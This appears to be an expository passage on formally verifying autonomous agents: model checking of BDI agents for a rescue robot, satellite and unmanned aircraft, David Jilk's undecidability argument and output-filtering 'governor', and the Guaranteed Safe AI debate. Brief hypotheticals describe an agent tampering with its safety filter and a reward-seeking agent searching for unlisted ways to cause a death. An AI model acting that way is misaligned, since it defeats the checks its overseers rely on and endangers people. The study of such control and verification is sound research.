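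Winikoff and Cranefield considered making agents easier to test by keeping their trees small or turning off retrying, but either change would reduce the flexibility and robustness that make BDI agents useful. Where mistakes could be serious, they recommended precautions outside the agent, just as an airline trains and certifies a pilot but also provides a co-pilot. They also saw promise in model checking, although in 2014 it could handle only quite small agent programs.

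## Model checking a rescue robot, a satellite and an unmanned aircraft

A model checker covers every run of an agent, so nobody has to choose which runs to test. But the agent must be small enough to search, and checking any property of the outside world requires a description of that world. Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis, Matt Webster and their colleagues, most of them at the University of Liverpool, reduced both problems by checking only the part of a machine that makes decisions and comparing those decisions with the agent's own beliefs instead of with the facts.

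### A deciding agent above a controller

*Verifying autonomous systems* describes machines with three layers. The bottom layer is hardware, such as sensors, motors and thrusters. The middle layer is a conventional control system that makes continuous small adjustments, as an autopilot does to hold a course. The top layer is a BDI agent that makes occasional large decisions, such as choosing a destination, and leaves the controller to carry them out. The agent steps in again only when a new situation arises, a decision is due or the controller seems to be going wrong.

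Engineers already know how to test hardware and analyse controllers mathematically. A model checker can't list all of a controller's states, because quantities such as speed vary continuously, but the agent works with much coarser facts. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) describes a satellite whose controller might record a thruster's fuel pressure as 65.3, while the agent needs to know only whether the thruster is broken. An "abstraction engine" between the two converts readings into facts for the agent, and the agent's decisions into commands for the controller.

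This division makes the agent small enough to check, but it moves some important judgements out of the part the team checks. For example, the abstraction engine contains the rule for when a thruster counts as broken. If that rule is wrong, the agent will reason correctly from a false belief, and a check of the agent alone will not reveal the mistake.

The team writes its agents in Gwendolen, a language based on Jason. Gwendolen's achievement goals are declarative, but its plans have the same form as AgentSpeak's and also omit the effects of their actions.

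### Reading beliefs and intentions from the program

The team's checker, AJPF, runs the agent program itself, whereas many model checkers search a simplified model that an engineer has built by hand. AJPF extends Java PathFinder, which NASA developed to check Java programs, and the Gwendolen interpreter is written in Java. Whenever a run could continue in more than one way, AJPF follows one continuation, then goes back and follows the others. It also turns back when it reaches a state it has already explored. AJPF and a toolkit for writing interpreters make up the MCAPL framework.

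Running the program itself avoids the mistakes an engineer might make when modelling it, though the interpreter may still contain errors. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2011) acknowledge in *Model checking agent programming languages* that they did not prove their GOAL interpreter equivalent to the language's published definition.

The properties combine □ and ◊ with five symbols:

| Symbol | When it is true |
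|---|---|
| B*f* | *f* follows from the agent's beliefs, by the programming language's own rules |
| G*f* | *f* is one of the agent's goals |
| I*f* | *f* is one of the agent's goals, and the agent has selected a plan for it |
| A*f* | the last action that changed the environment was this agent doing *f* |
| P*f* | *f* is something the agent could perceive in its environment at that moment |

AJPF only has to look up the agent's data to apply these definitions, because none of them uses possible worlds. It normally does this at the end of each reasoning cycle.

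This simplicity has drawbacks. I*f* requires the agent to have selected a plan that "can achieve" *f*, but the interpreter finds plans by their triggers, without examining what they would do. A robot could therefore count as intending to free a survivor while following a plan that would bury the survivor deeper. The symbol B applies only to single facts, so AJPF can check whether a robot believes that the path is clear, but not whether it believes that moving forward will eventually cause a collision.

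### From facts to beliefs

The usual safety property is □¬*bad*, which means that nothing bad ever happens. Dennis and colleagues replace it with □B¬*bad*, which means that the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening. They likewise replace ◊*good*, which means that something good eventually happens, with ◊B*good*. For the water tank, an engineer could check □B¬*flood* using only the agent's program and a list of the readings it might receive, without modelling the water.

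They describe the new property in words as the agent never believing that something bad happens, but that would be □¬B*bad*, a different property. The table compares the two for carbon monoxide in a bedroom.

| What the agent's records contain | B¬*gas* | ¬B*gas* |
|---|---|---|
| "there is no gas" | true | true |
| "there is gas" | false | false |
| nothing about gas | false | true |
| both statements | true | false |

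If an agent's beliefs are consistent, the last row never occurs, and □B¬*gas* implies □¬B*gas*. The reverse is true only if the agent always has a belief about whether there is gas. A household agent with no gas detector may have no information about gas, so it never believes that there is gas, but it doesn't believe that the air is safe either.

The two properties also coincide for an agent that, like Kowalski's, treats whatever it can't derive as false. This provides little reassurance, because such an agent satisfies both properties even if it has no detector.

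The weaker property is also easier to write in AJPF. B applies only to single facts, so an engineer who wants to check B¬*gas* has to introduce a separate fact for the absence of gas, such as *air_safe*, and decide what evidence should make the agent believe it. Working that out is useful, but an engineer who checks only the weaker property can skip it.

Fisher, Dennis and Webster apply the same idea to intentions:

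B(φ ⇒ ◊*bad*) ⇒ ¬Iφ

Under this rule, an agent does not intend φ if it believes that φ will eventually lead to something bad. This is logically the same as the rule against intending any action that the agent believes will lead to harm, and it has the same weakness. An agent with no beliefs about consequences satisfies it automatically, and Gwendolen's plans do not supply such beliefs. AJPF can't test the rule as written because the belief in it is a conditional statement, not a single fact. In practice, the rule serves as a principle behind the more specific properties that the team checked.

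### Every combination of percepts

An agent running alone in a model checker would receive no percepts, or pieces of sensor information. The team therefore works out from the agent's program which percepts the agent could receive. A small program then takes the place of the environment. Each time the agent acts, this program picks a combination of percepts at random, and AJPF explores every combination it could have picked. Three yes-or-no percepts give 8 possibilities after one action and 64 after two.

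Engineers call this an over-approximation, because it is meant to include everything the real environment could send, plus some things it couldn't. When Dennis and colleagues checked a cruise control agent for a car, AJPF explored runs in which the driver braked and accelerated at the same time. A property that holds in all these runs also holds in the realistic ones. If the property fails, the engineer must work out whether the failing run could really happen. Even contradictory readings may be realistic, since a faulty sensor could send them.

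Dennis and colleagues also left out some possibilities to keep the searches manageable. In their model, percepts change only when the agent acts, as though reasoning took no time, so the checks don't cover a fuel line bursting while the agent is choosing a plan. Most checks also use only a few of the percepts the agent could receive. The model of the world is conservative only about the percepts they included, although they call it "extremely conservative in its assumptions". For the satellite, they list the inputs beside each result, so a reader can see what each proof covers.

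An engineer can strengthen a result by adding assumptions about sensors and controllers as explicit premises. Suppose AJPF shows that the agent will reach its destination if the controller carries out every command. If another team proves that the controller does so, the two results together show that the agent will get there. In other methods, such assumptions may be hidden in a model's code, where even the people who wrote it can overlook them. Assumptions stated as premises still have to be shown to be true, but readers can see what they are.

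AJPF is slow, partly because each step of an agent involves many steps of the underlying Java program. Dennis and colleagues compared it with Spin, a widely used model checker, on two robots that collect and burn rubbish. AJPF took 9 hours to explore 23,655 states, whereas Spin had explored 333,413 states in 65 seconds using an earlier translation of the same robots. The team has since tried using AJPF to generate models for faster checkers. Other researchers have designed vGOAL, a variant of GOAL, with verification in mind.

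### The rescue robot

After an earthquake, a robot searches a grid of squares for a survivor. It may leave once it believes that it has found someone or that the area is empty:

□(B*can_leave* ⇒ (B*found* ∨ B*area_empty*))

At each step, the stand-in environment either shows the robot a human or does not. AJPF confirmed that the property holds whichever happens.

The property does not guarantee that the robot finds anyone. When the robot moves on from a square where it has seen nobody, it records the square as empty. If someone is buried there too deep in rubble for the sensors to detect them, the robot will eventually leave that person behind, and the property will still hold. *Verifying autonomous systems* concludes that the robot is not incorrect in this case, because it made the best decision it could with the information it had.

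Dennis and colleagues show what it takes to prove that the robot really finds the survivor. Using a grid of nine squares, they first checked that if the robot never believes it sees a human, it will eventually believe that it has been in every square. They then added three premises:

- the robot believes it sees a human exactly when they are in the same square;
- the robot believes it is in a given square exactly when it is there;
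- the human stays in one square.

Suppose the robot never believes it sees the human. Then it will eventually believe it is in the human's square. By the premise about movement, it really is there, and the human is still there. By the premise about sensors, the robot must now believe it sees the human, which contradicts the assumption. So at some point the robot believes it sees the human, and the premise about sensors implies that they are then in the same square.

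An automatic theorem prover confirmed this argument for the nine-square grid. But the argument fails if the survivor can crawl from an unsearched square into one the robot has already searched. The proof also assumes that the sensors never miss anyone, although a missed survivor is what a rescue team would worry about most.

A second robot lifts rubble. The team checked separately that the searcher sends a message when it finds someone and that the lifter responds to the message by freeing the person. Together, these results imply that if every message arrives, then whenever the searcher believes it has found someone, the lifter will eventually believe that the person is free. Checking the robots one at a time leaves the model checker fewer states to explore in each check.

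In another version, the lifter keeps removing rubble until its sensors report that the area is clear. AJPF cannot show that the sensors will ever report this. It can show that once the lifter believes it knows where the human is, it will eventually either intend to free the human or believe that the human is already free. To prove more, Dennis and colleagues add the premise that whenever the lifter intends to free the human, it will eventually believe that the rubble is clear. This premise supplies part of what the lifter's plan leaves out, a statement that following the plan leads to the wanted result, but the engineer has written it into the theorem instead of the agent.

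### The satellite

Satellites in low orbit need some independence because a ground station can communicate with one for only 5 to 15 minutes each time it passes overhead. The team's satellites move into formation using thrusters along three axes. Each thruster has two fuel lines, so the agent can switch lines if one bursts.

Ideally, the satellite would always believe that it was on its path, but gas escaping from a broken fuel line can push it off. The team checked a more modest property instead:

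□(B¬*on_path* ⇒ ◊I*on_path*)

Whenever the satellite believes that it is off its path, it will eventually intend to return, even if its thrusters are too badly damaged for it to succeed. It must first notice that it has drifted, and engineers have to establish that it will by analysing its sensors.

The most persuasive result came when the team tried to verify that, under suitable conditions, the satellite would always eventually get onto its path, and AJPF found runs in which it didn't. In one, a message telling the satellite to move elsewhere arrived while it was recovering from a broken fuel line. Its old and new goals interacted, and it tried to move to two places at once.

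The team had written this software without verification in mind, and had already tested it in simulation and on physical models of the satellites. In the simulations, a "gremlin" agent caused hardware failures at chosen moments. According to Dennis and colleagues, model checking still found errors that these tests had missed. For example, the agent did not properly handle a thruster that reported another fault just after the agent had repaired it. Such errors depend on events happening in an unusual order, so a tester could easily miss them, but finding them doesn't require a model of orbital physics.

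Proving that the satellite reaches its position requires more premises. One is that whenever the agent requests a route, it eventually believes it has one. Another is:

□(A*execute_plan* ⇒ ◊B*in_position*)

This resembles a consequence clause because it connects an action with a result, but the result is only a belief. To conclude that the satellite is in position, the engineer also has to assume that its belief is correct.

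Dennis and colleagues report the following checks, among others. "Arrives" means that the agent eventually believes it is holding its position.

| What AJPF confirmed | Faults allowed | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The satellite arrives, if routes are always available and always work | none | 33 | 10 s |
| The satellite arrives or believes a thruster is broken, if routes are always available | any of three thrusters | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
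| The satellite arrives, if routes are always available and work and repairs always succeed | one thruster | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| A lead agent believes four satellites have formed a line, if they all respond | none | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
| Whenever the lead agent believes the four are in a square, it later believes they are in a line, if they all respond | none | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

Comparing the first two rows gives a rough idea of how much faults add to the search, although the rows also differ in other ways. The third row covers only one thruster because the same check with all three was too large to build in a reasonable time. That result also depends on the assumption that a broken thruster never forces the agent to give up. The theorem does not cover what the agent will do if a thruster breaks beyond repair.

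The team therefore also verified a property that allows for unfixable faults:

◊(□B*on_path* ∨ B*informed*(*ground*, *problem*))

Eventually, either the agent believes from then on that it is on its path, or it believes it has told ground control about a problem. An operator would find this guarantee more useful than a stronger theorem whose assumptions might not hold in orbit.

### The aircraft

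Regulators certify an aircraft against set requirements, and the pilot obtains a separate licence. An unmanned aircraft may have no pilot in control, so its manufacturer has to provide evidence about the decisions a pilot would have made. Webster, Fisher and colleagues, in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, looked for such evidence in the UK's Rules of the Air. The rules run to about 15,000 words, and the team chose three:

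| Rule | Property checked |
|---|---|
| Turn right if another aircraft approaches head-on and there is a danger of collision | □(B*objectIsApproaching* ⇒ B*direction*(*right*)) |
| Make all turns to the left near an aerodrome, unless told otherwise | □((B*changeHeading* ∧ B*nearAerodrome* ∧ ¬B*toldOtherwise*) ⇒ ¬B*direction*(*right*)) |
| Do not taxi without permission | □(B*taxiing* ⇒ B*taxiClearanceGiven*) |

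An agent with 44 plans satisfied all three. Checking a property took minutes or hours, compared with milliseconds for a simpler version of the agent in Spin. The team then planted a mistake that stopped the agent from putting collision avoidance ahead of navigation. Near an aerodrome, it would start turning right to avoid another aircraft and then turn left to follow its route. AJPF found the mistake when it checked the property about turning right.

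The rules about turning right and turning left can conflict if another aircraft approaches just as the agent is due to change course near an aerodrome. In the Spin version, the property about turning left excludes this case. The version in the table does not exclude it, yet the agent satisfies both properties, which is possible only if the agent never records all the relevant facts at once. The proof therefore depends on how the agent keeps its records, and an engineer has to read the program to find out whether those records match the situation in the air.

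The property about turning right also relates two beliefs that the agent adds a few steps apart in a plan printed by Webster and colleagues. The agent first adds the belief that its direction is right, then the belief that an object is approaching. A jammed rudder would not affect the proof, because the agent records its new direction without waiting for a sensor to confirm it. The proof might still succeed even if the agent ignored the sensor's warning altogether. If no other plan added the belief about an approaching object, an agent that never used this plan would never hold that belief and would satisfy the property trivially. A property that started from the sensor's message would be more informative.

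Another difficulty is that a good pilot sometimes breaks the rules. Suppose the agent and another aircraft are heading straight at each other, and the other aircraft drops its left wing, a sign that it is about to turn left. Turning right would take the agent into its path, so the agent should turn left. The team added plans for this, and the agent no longer satisfied the original property. They replaced it with properties that depend on what the other aircraft seems to intend, and the new agent satisfied those. Webster and colleagues argue, reasonably, that pilots are expected to interpret the rules this way. But changing a property because the agent's new behaviour seems better is a matter of validation, and AJPF cannot determine whether the new property is right.

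Webster, Cameron and colleagues, in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, extended the work to a larger set of rules and to good practice that experts described in interviews. Some of the new properties rely heavily on other parts of the aircraft. Three rules require the aircraft to turn right, to take all possible measures against a collision and to avoid flying dangerously close to others. The team represents all of them with one property:

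□(B*intruderAircraft* ⇒ ◊B*flightPhase*(*emergencyAvoid*))

If the agent believes that another aircraft is on a collision course, it will eventually believe that it has begun an emergency manoeuvre. This satisfies all three rules only if the route planner then steers right and around the other aircraft. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so an agent that reacted after an hour would still satisfy the property.

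One rule forbids flying within 500 feet of any person, vessel, vehicle or structure. To check it against another aircraft, the team built a more detailed environment with positions, speeds and headings. They checked the property □¬B*separationUnsafe*, which means that the agent never believes the distance is unsafe. The environment gave the agent the belief *separationUnsafe* exactly when the modelled distance fell below 500 feet, so within the model the property holds exactly when the distance is never unsafe. The team also checked the property with the sensor detecting the other aircraft at different ranges, from 16,700 to 20,000 feet in steps of one metre.

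This result comes closer to what a regulator wants to know, because it concerns distance as well as belief. But it is much narrower, covering only one other aircraft that approaches roughly head-on while both aircraft stay at a constant height. The team also assumed accurate sensors for this result. In *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, however, Webster, Fisher and colleagues used a probabilistic checker to study a sensor that is only 95% accurate.

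### Knowing and unknowing danger

Fisher, Dennis and Webster argue that an engineer can show that an agent never knowingly chooses something dangerous. They do not claim that their proofs guarantee safe outcomes, because nobody can model the real world precisely enough to be certain what an action will do. If an accident then happens, the cause is something the agent didn't know rather than a decision to accept the danger. They think this difference matters to the public as well as to engineers, since few safeguards would protect people from a robot that deliberately caused harm.

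They also compare the agent with a human pilot. A safety assessment usually assumes that a pilot with the right information will try to keep the aircraft safe. An engineer can inspect an agent's intentions in detail, which nobody can do with a pilot's, so a checked agent offers better evidence of its intentions than a human does.

Comparing the agent to a human pilot also makes it look better than it should. A licensed pilot has years of training and ordinary knowledge of the world, so will recognise many dangers that nobody listed in advance. People also blame pilots for not knowing something they ought to know. An agent knows only what its designers gave it or enabled it to learn, so showing that it never knowingly chose a danger may only move the fault to the designers. David Jilk objects more broadly that layered designs of this kind confuse an agent's intentions with its actions and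 their outcomes.

Fisher, Dennis and Webster accept that their check is only half of what is needed. Someone also has to analyse how accurate and reliable the agent's beliefs are. The cruise control example shows how the two halves can fit together. Loos and colleagues had already proved that cars avoid collisions if they keep to certain limits, including a safe distance calculated from their speeds, their braking power and the time they take to react. Dennis and colleagues then checked their own agent, which also pursues goals such as driving at the speed limit:

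□(A*accelerate* ⇒ B*safe*)

The agent accelerates only when it believes it is a safe distance from the car in front. If it holds that belief only when the calculated distance is safe, its other goals will not make it accelerate when it shouldn't. The belief is precisely defined, and a separate proof shows why it matters.

For many hazards, no such proof exists, and checking that an agent's beliefs are accurate may not reveal which beliefs it lacks. Suppose that a household agent written in Gwendolen correctly believes that the window is shut, the heater is lit and the bedroom is warm, but has no belief about carbon monoxide. It satisfies □¬B*gas*, which means that it never believes there is gas. If a programmer gave it a detector, it might start to believe that there was gas and so violate the property, even though it would be safer than before, provided it responded to the alarm.

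## David Jilk's case against guarantees for agents

The proofs about the satellite and the aircraft came with stated limits. Other writers on AI safety wrote with fewer qualifications about "ensuring" or "proving" that a future general AI would behave well, and David Jilk set out to show that nobody can do this. Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, presents a theorem that no program can check every agent against a set of rules. He then argues, less formally, that a proof about an agent's intentions establishes little about what will happen. This informal argument is harder to answer than the theorem, which has a gap and, even after repair, rules out less than it appears to.

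### Good histories

In each cycle, Jilk's agent performs an action and then receives a percept. A history is the alternating sequence of actions and percepts so far.

A rule of conduct is a set G of histories that count as Good. For the household agent with the window and the gas heater, G might contain every history in which the heater never burns while the window is shut. Jilk classifies whole histories because the same action can be harmless in one context and dangerous in another.

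G is trivial if it contains no histories at all or every possible history. It is viable if it meets two conditions:

- the empty history, before the agent has done anything, is Good;
- for every Good history *h* and every percept *p*, there is an action *a* such that *h* followed by *a* and then *p* is also Good.

Jilk intends the second condition to ensure that the agent always has a Good action available.

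A policy P gives the agent's next action after each history. It has property V if, for every Good history *h* and every percept *p*, the history *h* followed by P(*h*) and then *p* is Good, so the agent never turns a Good history into a Bad one. V is slightly stricter than requiring good behaviour from a fresh start, because it also covers Good histories that the agent's own choices would never produce. Verifying an agent, in Jilk's sense, means finding out whether its policy has V.

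### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Rice proved a limit on checking programs written in any language that can express every computation. If a property depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no program can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has the property.

This follows from Alan Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose someone had a perfect checker for V. For any program M, one could build an agent that runs M to the end before each action, then does whatever some known safe policy would do. If M stops, the agent behaves exactly like the safe policy and has V. If M never stops, the agent never acts, so it lacks V, which requires an action after every Good history. Checking this agent for V would therefore show whether M stops. Since no program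 can do that for every M, there can be no perfect checker for V.

The same difficulty arises with agents that would do more damage than a hung agent. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that searches the even numbers greater than 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a forbidden safe if it finds one. The program is harmless if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have not settled. It passes tests of up to a million steps, but certifying that it will never open the safe would prove the conjecture.

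To apply Rice's theorem, Jilk needs one policy that lacks V and one that has it. The first is easy to construct. He takes a Bad history, traces it back to a point where it was still Good, and has the policy repeat the action that came next. For the second, he defines a policy P<sub>G</sub> that responds to each Good history with an action that keeps the history Good whatever percept follows. If both policies exist, the theorem implies that no program can verify every agent.

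### A gap in the proof

P<sub>G</sub> has to act before the percept arrives, so it needs a single action that is Good for every percept. Viability ensures only that each percept has some Good action, which may differ from one percept to another.

Suppose the only actions and percepts are 0 and 1, and a history is Good if each action equals the percept that follows it. This is like requiring the agent to call every coin toss correctly. G is non-trivial because some histories contain a wrong call. It is also viable by Jilk's definition, because whichever percept comes next, the action that matches it is Good.

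But no policy has V, because the coin can land the other way whatever the agent calls. A one-line program that answers "no" about every agent is therefore a perfect verifier for this G, so the theorem as Jilk states it is false.

Reordering the condition repairs it. With ∀ for "for every" and ∃ for "there is", the two versions are:

- Jilk's condition: ∀*h* ∈ G, ∀*p*, ∃*a*: *h a p* ∈ G
- the repaired condition: ∀*h* ∈ G, ∃*a*, ∀*p*: *h a p* ∈ G

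The coin game fails the repaired condition, and any G that meets the condition has a policy like P<sub>G</sub>. Jilk could have made another repair with a condition he defines but doesn't use in the proof. He calls a rule "consequence-independent" if the final percept never affects whether a history is Good, so an action that is Good for one percept is Good for all of them.

Rice's theorem also requires P<sub>G</sub> to be computable. Suppose a rule demands that the agent's *n*th action be 1 if the *n*th program on some complete list eventually stops, and 0 otherwise. A Good action always exists, but no program can always find it, so "no" is again the right answer about every agent. P<sub>G</sub> is computable if there are finitely many actions and percepts and a program can decide which histories are Good, because P<sub>G</sub> can then try each action against each percept until it finds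 one that is safe for all of them. The theorem then holds, and the rules an engineer could build into a machine would normally meet these conditions.

### What the theorem leaves open

The repaired theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all agents. Jilk acknowledges that someone can still prove a particular agent is safe, such as one that never does anything. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) uses a similar result to argue that developers should build systems with guarantees from the start instead of trying to certify an arbitrary system afterwards.

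One way to do this is to rely on features that a checker can read directly from the program. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) notes that Rice's theorem does not cover structural properties, such as whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, but adds that safety is a matter of behaviour, not structure. Structure can still determine behaviour. For example, a program that has no command for lighting the heater and cannot acquire one will never light it, and a checker can establish this without predicting anything else the program does.

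A model checker can also automatically check an agent with finitely many states, provided that a finite-state machine can track whether the history is still Good. It checks every combination of the agent's state and the machine's state. Jilk writes that an automatic procedure for verifying an agent before it runs "is impossible because it is not computable", but that is true only of a procedure that must handle every agent, which the tool that checked the satellite's software did not have to do.

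Every physical computer has finite memory, so the theorem never strictly applies to one, but this is of limited help because the number of states can be extremely large. Pérez-Acle proves a related result about time. If a rule covers only the first *T* steps of a program, a checker can always decide whether the program complies. But any checker that is always right takes nearly *T* steps on some programs, which is little better than running them.

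Pérez-Acle also separates two tasks that Jilk's theorem treats as one. A gatekeeper can confirm any violation of a ban by running the program until the violation happens, but no gatekeeper can confirm compliance for every program that complies. For a duty, such as eventually answering every request, neither compliance nor violation can always be confirmed. Any reliable *n*-bit list of permitted programs must leave out some safe program about *n* bits long.

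In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, however, the trouble came from programs constructed to cause it, not from typical ones. The result therefore matters most for an agent that might try to outwit its checker. Even then, a gatekeeper doesn't need to determine whether every program is safe. It can refuse any program it can't certify, including some safe ones, as long as it can certify those it must admit. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) supports a similar approach. It proves that no fixed verifier can certify every case that complies with a policy, and it recommends verifying individual cases as they arise.

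### A filter on the agent's output

Jilk objects to proofs about particular agents because they take too much work. Developers of a general AI would change its code constantly, and each change would need a new proof. If the agent learns, the proof must cover everything it might learn from every possible sequence of percepts. Chip designers do verify microprocessors, but they know before they start what the chip has to do, while the specification of a general AI would keep changing.

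He therefore proposes a separate program, the "deontological governor", that sits between the agent and its motors. It receives the history so far and the agent's proposed action, and passes the action on only if the result is Good. Otherwise, it substitutes a Good action. Safety shields apply a similar idea to an agent's plans. The theorem does not rule out this filter, because the filter checks one action at a time and does not need to predict what the agent's program will do. Developers need to verify the filter only once, however much the agent learns.

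Jilk claims that if G is viable, the filter can always find a substitute by trying each action in turn. This claim has the same gap as his proof, and here the gap has practical consequences. Suppose a pedestrian is standing in front of a car that can no longer stop in time. Whether the pedestrian steps left or right, some way of steering would miss them, but the car must steer before it sees which way they go. The filter can try every action and find none that is safe in both cases. Under the repaired condition this could not happen, but the car's designers would then have to ensure that the car never got into such a position.

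Jilk does discuss other limits of the filter. A change to the sensors or motors requires a new G. The rules must also forbid the agent from tampering with the filter. If the agent can write successor agents, G has to distinguish safe programs from unsafe ones, and the original theorem applies again. Requiring every successor to carry the same filter might avoid this, but it would restrict successors to the same kinds of inputs and outputs. Jilk is also unsure whether a program could decide which actions would install the filter correctly.

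The hardest part is writing G. The filter compares actions with rules about actions, but people care about results. Deriving the rules from the results people want requires a model of how motor movements affect the world, including the people in it. Jilk argues that predictions from physics are limited, partly because small differences in starting conditions can have large effects, and that predictions from psychology and sociology are much weaker.

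### Provably good intentions

Jilk begins his argument about intentions with a deliberately absurd example. A large agent contains a small one with two possible outputs, which mean "I choose a Good action" and "I choose a Bad action". The small agent must always give the first output. A developer can write such a program in one line and easily prove that it complies. "The developers have created an agent with provably good intentions," Jilk writes. But the rest of the large agent determines what happens, and it could respond to every "Good" by doing something terrible.

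Jilk thinks that layered designs are a less extreme case of the same mistake. He criticizes the three-layer design in *Verifying autonomous systems*, in which the Liverpool team verified only the deciding agent, and Ronald Arkin's work on an "ethical governor" for military robots. In Jilk's view, such designs make verification tractable "by leaving out the hard part". He quotes Miles Brundage's point that the laws of war can depend on whether a building is a church or a hospital, or whether a woman is pregnant, which neither people nor machines can always tell.

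The comparison with Jilk's absurd machine is fairer to some proofs than to others. Nothing outside that machine's small agent could affect whether its proof holds. With the satellite, however, the model checker found the agent trying to move to two places at once, and removing that error made a real accident less likely. The aircraft's property about turning right is much closer to the absurd machine, because it would still hold if the rudder jammed. A good way to judge any such proof is to ask how badly the rest of the machine could behave without making the proof false.

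Jilk's other example is a machine with the rule "never kill a human". Even if it can reliably recognise humans, it still needs a definition of killing. Its designers could list methods, such as weapons and poisons, but the list would never be complete, and an agent that gained some reward from a death would find a method that wasn't on it. If they instead forbade the agent to be "the cause" of a death, they would have to define "cause", which raises questions about responsibility and acceptable risk. For example, if a nurse robot opens a window at a patient's request and the patient catches a fatal chill, it is not obvious whether the definition should count the robot as the cause.

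The importance of an incomplete list depends on how the agent finds its plans. An agent that chooses from a fixed plan library may happen to kill in an unlisted way, as the household agent does with the heater, but it doesn't search for one. An agent that invents new plans to maximise a reward effectively searches for omissions in the list. Jilk's argument is strongest against this second kind of agent, and the Liverpool team's checks did not cover agents that plan or learn for themselves.

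The team had also anticipated much of the criticism. Three years before Jilk's paper, it had limited its guarantees to the agent's decisions. Its method also lets engineers revise their assumptions about the agent's surroundings without changing their model of the agent. Jilk acknowledges in a footnote that the team discusses at length the difficulty of predicting consequences. His remaining complaint is that it does not distinguish as clearly between intentions and actions. This complaint is fair, because the team's checker records a command to the controller as an "action" before the controller has carried it out.

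Jilk accepts that abstract verification can be useful for autonomous systems in "a narrow and regulated domain". A satellite keeping formation operates in such a domain, and an aircraft following the Rules of the Air largely does too. The two sides hardly disagree about these machines. Jilk's conclusion is about general AI, which would have to work in any environment, and about the use of words such as "guarantee" to describe it.

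### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers have since tried to include the outside world in the proof, which Jilk considered hopeless. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of methods that aim for "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees". Ammann (2025), in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, summarises the three parts these methods share. A world model predicts the effects of each of the AI's outputs. A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier checks that the AI's outputs meet the specification, relative to the world model.

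Like Jilk's filter, this arrangement controls the AI's outputs without examining the AI itself. However, the verifier uses predicted consequences instead of a list of permitted actions. A BDI agent's plan library omits what state an action brings about. The world model would supply this information outside the agent, where other people could read it and object.

A proof of this kind is still about a model, not the real world. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, illustrates the difference with the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had verified that the lander's software was free of certain internal faults, but they had no proof that the spacecraft would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes around 20% of the risk to software, so even perfect software would have left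 about 80% of the risk.

Ammann replies that a model can be incomplete and still support a guarantee if it errs in the safe direction, as the Liverpool team's over-approximation of percepts was meant to. For example, the statement that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees may be true and useful even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. An engineer could assume that a heater gives off carbon monoxide at the highest rate for any heater of its type, and prove without simulating the flame that the air stays breathable. But the engineer would have to know that carbon monoxide needed a limit.

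The two sides applied these ideas to the question of whether a machine that makes DNA could produce a dangerous virus. Dickson argues that predicting a new virus's effects would require simulating a human body, with its 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. Ammann thinks a much narrower check would be enough. A program could compare each of the virus's proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the sequence if any pair might let the virus in. Because this check errs on the side of safety, it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

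In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds calls this sort of modelling "wildly past the state of the art", noting that the function of about 40% of human RNA is unknown. Dickson points out that a sequence could also do harm if someone inserted it directly into a cell's DNA. Ammann's check would miss this because it only tests whether a virus can enter cells by itself. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, prefers a simpler scheme, in which a biosafety board approves a list of sequences and the machine makes only those. Engineers could plausibly prove that such a machine keeps to the list, but the board would still be responsible for whether the list is safe.

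Dickson also objects that advocates promise a failure rate of zero. Ammann denies this and says that a verifier could prove a limit, such as a probability of at most 1% that part of a system will exceed 15°C. In case the world model is wrong, a monitor can compare the model's predictions with what happens and hand control to a more cautious backup when they diverge. This protects only against errors that show up in the measurements, so it would miss carbon monoxide in a house with no detector.

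In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds approves of monitoring but says it would be pointless for anyone who had a guarantee. Hatfield-Dodds also accuses advocates of changing the subject, because they cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that guarantees are feasible but the dangers of advanced AI in general to argue that guarantees are important. Hatfield-Dodds considers the programme "vaporware" until someone demonstrates a working system. Omohundro answers that powerful AI systems will find and exploit any weakness that a proof has not excluded, so a complex system without a proof is probably unsafe. Even if correct, this argument for needing guarantees doesn't show that they are possible.

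Ammann concedes much of the point about domains. The methods suit power grids and supply chains but not chatbots or problems that depend on what particular individuals will do. This is close to Jilk's own exception for narrow domains. Ammann hopes developers can produce many narrow applications that would together protect much of the infrastructure a dangerous AI might attack.

### Cheaper proofs, difficult models

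Jilk's complaint about the effort proofs require is weaker now than when he made it. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple launched to develop guarantees of this kind. ARIA (2025) announced that it had stopped selecting a team for the programme's machine-learning strand, and that it would widen the work on mathematical tools from the control of physical systems to areas such as software and hardware verification. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* describes tools that would let "fleets of AI agents" produce formally verified software very quickly. As evidence of how fast AI is progressing, it cites a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself, which would have taken a human engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. That task involved programming rather than proof, but if AI systems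 can also redo a proof whenever the code changes, Jilk's comparison with chip design is much less convincing.

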